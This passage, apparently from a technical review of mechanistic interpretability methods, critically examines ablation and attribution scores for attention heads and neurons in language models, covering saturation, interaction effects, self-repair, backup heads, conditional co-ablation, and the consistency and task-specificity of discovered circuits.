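Accuracy has the same problem when it is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, so only a large effect would change its accuracy. The average log probability of the right word on that task was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could lower this to 29% without changing accuracy if the right word still ranked first.

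Huang therefore ranked heads by log probability, using half of the examples to select the top five and the other half to test them. Ablating a selected head lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. None of 1,000 random groups of five lowered it as much per head, and neither did any of 1,000 groups matched by layer, which averaged 0.051. The order of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

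These controls establish that the heads matter for copying, but not that their effect is specific to it. Huang subtracted each group's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. About 8% of the random groups had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads, and in a planned repeat with more examples, 27% did. Huang also used only zero ablation, and four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so some of them may supply a nearly constant signal, as Yavuz's neurons do.

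How researchers compare two rankings can also create a result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the top ten heads of an ordinary model with the top ten of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, and fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Suppose only four heads in each model have a score above zero. If the rule fills the other six places with the first heads on the list, two models with no important heads in common can still share six of their top ten.

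### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

A score also depends on the tokens whose prediction it measures. For pruning, Mishra compared a ranking of attention heads based on the final answer with one based on the written reasoning, from which the answer can usually be predicted. Two of the four models were trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how predictable the answer was in each model, and how much lower accuracy was after pruning with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one.

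| Model | Loss on the answer after reasoning | Rise in loss without the reasoning | Accuracy cost in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

A loss of 0.00065 means the model gives the answer a probability of about 99.9%, which leaves almost no signal for ranking heads. In each of the two R1 models, one head accounted for at least 97% of the total importance, so the order of the others was close to arbitrary.

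The loss of accuracy in the two small models is well established, since it appeared in all five repetitions for each model. Mishra repeated the 7B experiments only three times, and the difference in the larger R1 model ranged from −18.8 to +22.8 points.

Saturation probably doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. Mishra also ranked heads by their effect on the answer when the model had to give it without any reasoning. These answers were hard to predict, so the measure was far from saturated, yet pruning by this ranking did just as badly, scoring 27.6 points below the reasoning-based ranking in the small R1 model and 35.9 points below it in the small Qwen model. A simpler explanation for both failures is that the pruned models had to write out their reasoning to solve the problems, and only the ranking based on reasoning tokens measured which heads they needed for that.

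Mishra also warns that *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, can hide the damage from pruning, but the evidence for this is thin. Perplexity clearly showed the damage in the small R1 model, where pruning by the answer-based ranking raised the loss on reasoning text by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. In the 7B models, pruning by the answer-based ranking gave slightly *lower* losses than pruning by the reasoning-based one. This contradicts the accuracy result only in the Qwen model, where the 20.5-point drop in accuracy is itself uncertain. Mishra's recommendation to measure accuracy is still sensible, because a model can predict most of a written solution well and get the decisive step wrong.

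### Importance for reasoning in particular

In the last experiment, Mishra tried to separate components that matter for reasoning from those that matter for text in general. The "reasoning-specific" score was a component's importance on reasoning text minus its importance on comparable text without reasoning. For attention heads, the ranking by this score differed from the general ranking about as much as it changed when recomputed on other data, so there was no sign that the score measured anything separate.

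For neurons, Mishra ablated the top of each ranking and measured the rise in loss on reasoning text:

| Share of neurons ablated | Top by reasoning-specific score | Top by general importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Mishra concludes that protecting reasoning-specific components during pruning is worse than protecting generally important ones. This is reasonable advice for neurons if the aim is to preserve reasoning, although the experiment removed neurons rather than protecting them. The result is weak evidence against specialised neurons, because the general ranking selects neurons for their effect on reasoning text, which is also what the test measures. The reasoning-specific score avoids neurons that matter everywhere, so the neurons it selects have less of that effect. Testing whether it succeeded would also require measuring how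 much each ablation harms the model's performance on other kinds of text.

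## When effects of components do not add up

In real models, the effect of ablating several components together often differs from the sum of their separate effects, as with Mishra's groups of a hundred neurons. If ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and ablating another lowers it by 0.2, ablating both may not lower it by 0.5. A list of correct single scores can therefore be misleading about the effect of the group.

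Two made-up models show how effects can fail to add up. Each has two components whose outputs, *a* and *b*, are both 1, and ablating a component sets its output to 0. The first model computes max(*a*, *b*), so either component is enough to produce a 1, while the second computes *a* × *b*, which requires both.

| | max(*a*, *b*) | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating *a* alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating *b* alone | 0 | 1 |
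| Sum of the single losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting every component with a score of zero would remove both components of the first model and destroy its output. In the second model, the two scores add up to twice the total possible loss.

The *interaction term* is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out. With $E(M)$ for the loss from ablating the set $M$,

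$$I_{ab}=E(ab)-E(a)-E(b)$$

The interaction term $I_{ab}$ is positive when the components can replace each other and negative when they depend on each other. The Shapley value of *a* in a pair is $E(a)+\tfrac12 I_{ab}$, which equals 0.5 in both models.

Larger sets have an interaction term for every subset $T$ of two or more components:

$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}E(A)\qquad\qquad E(M)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq M}I_T$$

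If we add a third component, so that the output is max(*a*, *b*, *c*), removing any one or two components leaves the output unchanged, but removing all three lowers it by 1. The interaction of every pair is then 0 and the three-way interaction is 1, so testing only pairs would miss the redundancy. Computing every interaction term is impractical in a real circuit because the number of terms roughly doubles with each added component.

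### Removing a component and restoring it

Even the score of a single component depends on the state of the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of patching. *Noising* runs the model on the original input and gives one component its value from the second input. *Denoising* runs the model on the second input and restores one component to its original value. In the max model, noising *a* leaves the output unchanged, but denoising *a* when both components are off recovers the full output. In the product model, noising *a* loses the full output, and denoising *a* when both are off recovers none of it.

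The difference between the two scores is an interaction between the component and the parts of the model that carry information around it:

$$\text{INT}_c=\big[m(x)-m(x;\,a_c\leftarrow a_c(x'))\big]-\big[m(x';\,a_c\leftarrow a_c(x))-m(x')\big]$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output differs between the two inputs, how far the information that bypasses it differs, and how strongly the rest of the model curves between them. If the inputs are almost identical, or later layers respond in a straight line, the interaction is close to zero. They scored all the heads of GPT-2 small both ways and compared the rankings:

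| Task and second input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Mary-and-John, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| Mary-and-John, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks, correlations in larger models were as low as 0.10 and 0.15. These figures cover every head, including the many with tiny effects, so they may exaggerate the disagreement about the heads that matter. But some known members of the Mary-and-John circuit get misleading scores. Noising gives low scores to the circuit's backup heads, because other heads are doing the same job. Denoising gives scores near zero to the heads that mark "John" as a repeated name, because the later heads that use this mark are still running on the wrong input.

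Benchmarks built from compiled programs rarely test for this problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was zero for every component and input pair. A scoring method can therefore do perfectly on those 99 programs and still fail on an ordinary model.

### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022 when they ablated the three primary heads, which copy the right name to the output, and GPT-2 small could still do the Mary-and-John task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference:

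| | Intact model | Without the three primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The model loses a direct contribution of 2.52, but its logit difference falls by only 0.28. The eight backups offset 1.11 of the loss, and the other 133 heads offset 1.17, mainly because they no longer reduce the logit difference. The published list of backups therefore accounts for only about half of the compensation by attention heads.

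McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the predicted word's logit than before. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the word's logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts, so dropout can't explain the effect.

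Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from chosen tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was generally incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the logit rose after the ablation. Because of this variation, multiplying an ablation score by a fixed factor can't correct it.

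Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron at all. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final rescaling step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If nothing else reacts,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the rescaling factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the token's logit is 15, $\sigma$ is 2% larger than $\sigma'$, and the head's direct effect was 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, about the same as in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The logit difference is less exposed to it, since a 2% enlargement of a difference of 3.56 is only 0.07. They also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that partly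 erase what earlier components have written. When the head writes nothing, these neurons have less to erase.

Rankings by direct effect and by ablation disagree because the rest of the model can compensate for an ablated component. If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 and the rest of the model compensates for 90% of its loss, its ablation score is 0.2, so it ranks below a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and no compensation. McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger than the ablation score for most prompts and layers. They had expected the opposite, because ablating a layer also removes whatever later layers use from it. Both rankings underrate backup heads, which have little direct effect and can be ablated with little change as long as the primary heads work.

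### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component always opposes an earlier component, and that ablating the earlier one merely removes what the backup was opposing. On their account, the backup does not switch on when the earlier component fails, although its name suggests that it does.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the head adds, for a total of 0.6. Ablating the head lowers the total by 0.6, which is 0.4 less than the head's contribution. That 0.4 counts as self-repair, although the neuron still subtracts the same 40% as before. Ablating the neuron raises the total by 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 0.6. The single effects add up to a loss of 0.2, a third of the joint loss, even though every response is linear and no component can replace another.

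An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a switch, because it tests only one altered value. Ahmad and colleagues tested several. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A switch should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then come on, while a counterweight should change steadily.

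Most of the 81 later neurons and similar units tested changed steadily. In 68 of them, the response had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the earlier neurons. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at two intermediate settings with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence against a sharp switch. However, other smooth curves might also fit, and the response levelled off outside the normal range of values. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also fitted the pattern.

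A separate measurement supports this. When Gong and colleagues turned down the three primary heads in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. Calling the backup heads dormant is misleading because they begin to respond at the first step.

Counterweights may not explain all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context, one by one, from Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress the word the model is about to predict gradually stopped suppressing it. In a second experiment, later heads no longer received the retrieval heads' output directly, but everything else stayed the same. Suppression again weakened, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The suppressing heads therefore seem to respond to the retrieved signal itself, as a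 counterweight would, while the backup heads seem to need some further change in the model.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a component matters only when others are missing, the obvious remedy is to score it with those others removed. Gong and colleagues do this by ablating every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a chosen *primary set* $S$, and ranking the candidates by how much their effect grows:

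$$\text{score}_u(S)=D(v_{u\mid S})-D(v_u)$$

Here $v_u$ is the list of changes in all the logits when one ablates candidate $u$ alone, and $v_{u\mid S}$ is the list of further changes when one ablates it after $S$. The function $D$ measures the size of such a list:

$$D(v)=\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability and then averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has a size of zero. The measure doesn't require the right answer. A head that is equally important in both conditions also scores zero, so the subtraction removes importance that was there all along.

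Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can't always do this job. Take a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both with an activation of 1, and let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is working and 0 when it isn't. The model adds a fixed vector $w$ to its logits, multiplied by

$$q+(1-q)\,b$$

When $q$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, this is the max model again. In the intact model, $q=1$, so the multiplier is 1 whatever the value of $b$. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation (1), ablation effect (0) and gradient (0), and any score that depends only on these three quantities gives them the same value. Ablating the primary set makes $q=0$, so the multiplier becomes $b$. Ablating the backup then removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

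This existence proof covers perfectly dormant backups, but real backups leave some trace. The proof also doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence from the intact model, such as what a head attends to.

A second proof connects the score to the interaction terms. The change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all the interactions that include the candidate and at least one member of the primary set:

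$$v_{u\mid S}-v_u=\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S}I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

With three primary heads, the sum has seven terms for each candidate. The two ablations measure the total but not the individual terms. Scoring all 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts, but terms with opposite signs can cancel in the total.

The ablation results on the Mary-and-John task show how much single effects miss:

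| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss (of 2.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects nearly add up, so a researcher who tested the groups separately would not notice a problem. But the joint loss is 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the two group losses, so more than half of the damage appears only when both groups are missing. For random sets of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

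Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores separate the eight backups from the other 133 candidates:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* (layer-by-layer correction only) | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| The same AtP\* score, change after removing the primary heads | 0.938 |
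| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, regardless of the scoring method. AtP\* does almost as well as full ablation when one subtracts its score in the intact network from its score after the removal.

A ranking with an AUROC of 0.941 can still have errors near the top when only eight of 141 candidates are correct. Four of the top eight heads were known backups. The other four may be real backups that have not been documented, because with the primary heads removed, freezing the top eight at their normal outputs eliminated a further 0.90 of the logit difference, while freezing the eight known backups eliminated 0.57.

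Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the primary heads, so one could object that a method that does the same has an advantage. Gong and colleagues answered this objection by using the intact model alone to compile a second list of five heads that read and copy the right name but add little to the output. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUROC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation. The answer is convincing, but it also shows that the intact model contains usable evidence of which heads are backups. A head's attention to the right name identified the original eight backups with an AUROC of 0.96, although using this measure requires knowing what such heads do.

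The method's main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. One of the three correct heads was enough for an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. Sixteen wrong sets of three, chosen because removing them did about as much damage as removing the correct three, averaged 0.40. An analyst who starts from a wrong circuit will therefore get a ranking that looks just as precise but doesn't find the backups.

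The evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker in models other than GPT-2 small. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, then ten more from each method's ranking. The ten from conditional co-ablation always did more damage than random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. But the figure was 6.6 for attribution patching and 6.9 for AtP\*, which rank heads without removing any first. The large advantage in GPT-2 small comes from a task with well-hidden backups, and it is unclear how common such tasks are.

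### Neurons tested in every combination

When components are redundant, an accurate score can look wrong if it is judged against single ablations. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse and sort sequences and found that early components got high gradient scores even though ablating them one at a time did little damage. Ablating them together did 14 times the damage expected from the single ablations. Ye counts the high gradient scores as errors, but they may reflect the importance of the whole group better than the single ablations do.

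A group of six neurons is small enough to test every subset. Shilov and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for their six "an" neurons, which favour words that start with a vowel. They zeroed all other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones, and measured the KL divergence for all 64 subsets.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
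| All but the ones in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All but the ones in layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| Only the ones in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is by far the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Ranking by single ablation would put all six near zero, so it couldn't order them. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting".

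The neurons need not interact to produce this pattern, because the divergence itself isn't additive. Suppose each of six neurons adds exactly 2 to the logit gap between words that start with a vowel and all others, and the gap without them is −4. The divergence from the full model's prediction would then be:

| Neurons kept | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
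| Divergence | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 2.12 | 4.01 |

The effects on the logits add up exactly, but removing one neuron hardly changes the probabilities, because words that start with a vowel already have nearly all the probability. An interaction term therefore depends on both the set of components and the measure, and repeating the 64 tests with logit differences would show how much of the redundancy comes from the neurons themselves. In a different group, which copies names from the context, removing a single neuron had a large effect, raising the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

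An extreme case of joint dependence comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They ranked units by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then zeroed them from the top down until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Between 3 and 45 units were enough in each of 21 models. Most of these "neurons" are outputs of an MLP block's second matrix, so they are entries in the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here. In two small Llama models with four such units each, Qin and colleagues tested every subset:

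| Units zeroed | Highest perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Highest perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The jump is still very large when measured in loss rather than perplexity. In the 1B model, the four single effects on the loss add up to 0.09, but the joint effect is 11.4. By the formula for larger sets, about 10.6 of that is a four-way interaction, which no experiment on three or fewer of the units could have revealed.

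The search procedure explains part of the pattern. It stopped at the first set that caused a collapse, so the sets made up of the top one, two or three units were bound to have fairly mild effects. It did not guarantee this for the other subsets, such as the second, third and fourth units together, so their mild effects are evidence that the collapse requires all four units.

The function of the four units is less certain. Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but the units could still carry a large, nearly constant signal, as Yavuz's twelve neurons do. Setting the units to their average activations instead of zero would test for this.

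## Whether the selected components recur across inputs and belong to the task

In ablation tests, researchers usually average component scores over many examples of a task, select one set of components and measure the average effect of ablating it. A set can pass such a test even if few of its members matter on any one example, or if ablating it would damage every other task just as badly. The test therefore doesn't establish *consistency*, which means that the same components rank high on most examples of a task, or *specificity*, which means that ablating them hurts this task more than others.

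Li and Subramani measured both properties in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG and again with RelP, and selected the top 10%. They did this for attention heads and whole MLP blocks together (234 to 1,188 per model), and separately for single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They measured the effects of ablation on 200 other examples per task.

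### Consensus sets, reuse and the specificity gap

Let $C_i$ be the set selected on example $i$. The *consensus set* contains every component that belongs to at least a share $P$ of the $n$ selected sets:

$$S_P=\Big\{c:\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c\in C_i]\ \ge P\Big\}$$

*Reuse* is the average share of an example's set that the consensus set covers:

$$\text{Reuse}(P)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

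Suppose four examples select {a, b}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. With $P$ at 50%, the consensus set is {a, b}. It covers all of the first two sets and half of each of the other two, so reuse is 75%. With $P$ at 75%, only a remains in the consensus set, and reuse is 50%. If each of 1,000 examples selected a random 10% of components, no component would appear in half the sets, and reuse would be zero.

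For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when one ablates the consensus set of task $B$. With $T$ tasks, the *specificity gap* is

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition set lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other five sets one at a time lowers it by 10, 20, 20, 40 and 60 points. The other sets lower it by 30 points on average, so the gap is 30 points. But one of them lowers accuracy as much as the addition set does, which the average doesn't show.

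### Opposite results for large and small components

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse ($P$ = 50%) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Sets of heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example but are hardly specific to their task. Sets of neurons are specific but rarely recur. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism, and that neurons are too fine-grained to describe the task in general.

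The published reuse figures are somewhat higher than the formula gives. They match a simpler ratio, the size of the consensus set divided by the size of one example's set. For neurons, this ratio has medians of 3.9% and 4.5% when calculated from the set sizes that Li and Subramani list. It counts every consensus neuron as present in every example, although each may be missing from up to half of them. The formula would therefore give between half the published figure and the full figure, which doesn't change the contrast.

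The claim that the neuron sets are specific to their tasks is well supported. The gap persists under mean ablation, so it can't come only from removing a constant signal like the one in Yavuz's twelve neurons. Set size doesn't explain it either. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus set for the hard science questions has only 173 neurons, compared with an average of about 2,600 for the other five tasks. Yet ablating it hurts performance on those questions more than ablating the other sets does on average.

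Two tasks are exceptions. Ablating the neuron set for the Mary-and-John task leaves accuracy on that task unchanged, so the recurring neurons are not necessary for choosing the right name. Gemma 2 2B scores 51% on the logic task, where guessing would score 50%, so no ablation could lower its accuracy much.

### Why the two kinds of set differ

The MLP blocks explain much of the results for heads and MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG set for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so reuse must be high when a method ranks the MLP blocks above the heads. Ablating nearly all the MLP blocks would also presumably break the model on any task, so any specificity gap would be small.

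All 30 of the EAP-IG consensus sets (five models, six tasks) contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks. This undermines Li and Subramani's matched random control, because too few blocks remain outside the set to build it. In the two Gemma models, RelP's sets contain at most half of the MLP blocks, and the specificity gap averages about 13 points. In the other three models, RelP's sets usually contain more than half, and the gap is close to zero. Sets of large components may therefore be more specific than the headline figure of 0.7 suggests, if they don't include most of the model's MLP blocks.

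Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those exclusive to one, using only components selected on every example. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components generally hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Addition's exclusive components, however, accounted for 95% of its accuracy, while ablating them removed 25% of the other tasks' accuracy.

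In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the consensus sets of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing relevant to retrieve. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 47% of its attention on the names in Mary-and-John sentences and 34% on the digits in addition problems. Such a head can matter for both tasks without being specific to either. The evidence comes from only 16 prompts per task, and Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLP blocks do.

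Selecting a fixed top 10% of neurons lowers reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, this selects about 24,000 neurons on every example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. If the same 200 neurons performed the task on every example and the rest were selected at random, reuse would be under 1%. Selecting fewer neurons should then raise reuse, and the set sizes suggest that it does, but not enough to make the sets consistent. The table uses the same ratio of set sizes as the published figures.

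| Task, Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Consensus set as a share of an example's top 1% | As a share of its top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 15% | 4% |
| Mary-and-John | 9% | 8% |
| Colour questions | 32% | 29% |
| Hard science questions | 2% | 1% |

Another possible explanation is that components have several roles. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them (*superposition*). Two tasks that use different features in the same MLP block will then share the block, and two examples of one task may use different neurons because their content differs. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a small number of active features. Sets of features were about as specific as sets of neurons. Mean reuse was higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), but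 most of the difference came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Separating the roles seems to help with some tasks, but it doesn't generally produce sets that are both specific and consistent.

### What an average over examples can hide

Most rankings come from scores averaged over a dataset, which can hide how much a component's score varies between examples. A neuron that scores 3 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest ranks the same as one that scores 0.3 on all of them. Reporting how often each component ranks in the top *k*, along with its average score, would distinguish the two.

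*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem with a deliberate mixture. Half of the examples were additions, and half asked for the contents of a box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". The experiment used integrated gradients to select 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
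|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so researchers can't tell from its faithfulness score that it combines two mechanisms. It shares 55% of its edges with only the box circuit, 15% with only the addition circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who mistook the mixture for one task would probably look for a single algorithm that doesn't exist.

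The proposed remedy is to group examples with similar scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each group. This separated the two tasks perfectly without using their labels. Within a single task, it also separated the variants in the seven cases with the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. In the remaining cases, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the groups are hypotheses that still need testing.

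Some of the variation between examples is also error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent examples reduces the error to about 3% of the mean. But when many edges have similar scores, even small errors can change which ones are selected.

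Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement from the original dataset. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between repetitions is above 0.8. Their circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. However, many of these circuits were tiny, and replacing a single edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71.

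### Reworded and altered inputs

Studies disagree about how much rewording an input changes the set of selected components. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endlessly many patterns. They also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that these would use one circuit for all patterns. As the weights became sparser, circuits overlapped more across patterns but also across unrelated tasks, so they may have become less specific.

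Méloux and colleagues reported a much milder effect, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits found on paraphrased datasets. They averaged over a whole dataset before selecting edges, which removes much of the variation that Wu and colleagues saw between sentences. The 0.80 is higher than the bootstrap average of 0.56, but the two averages cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. The figures therefore don't show that paraphrasing changes a circuit less than resampling does.

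*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate texts, offers a better comparison. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the top 200 edges before and after rewording the instruction had a Jaccard index of 0.75. The index between two halves of the original data was only 0.65 to 0.70, so the rewording had no detectable effect beyond sampling error. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a sentence about Mary and John on which the circuit found from that sentence failed, while circuits found from some of its paraphrases worked.

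A component can also recur across inputs while responding to different signals. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair. When the name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A consensus set would include head 9.9 without showing this difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied with the wording of the sentence instead of the order of the names. Franco and colleagues also found that circuits for four languages in a multilingual model shared components, but some of the signals between those components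 were specific to one language.

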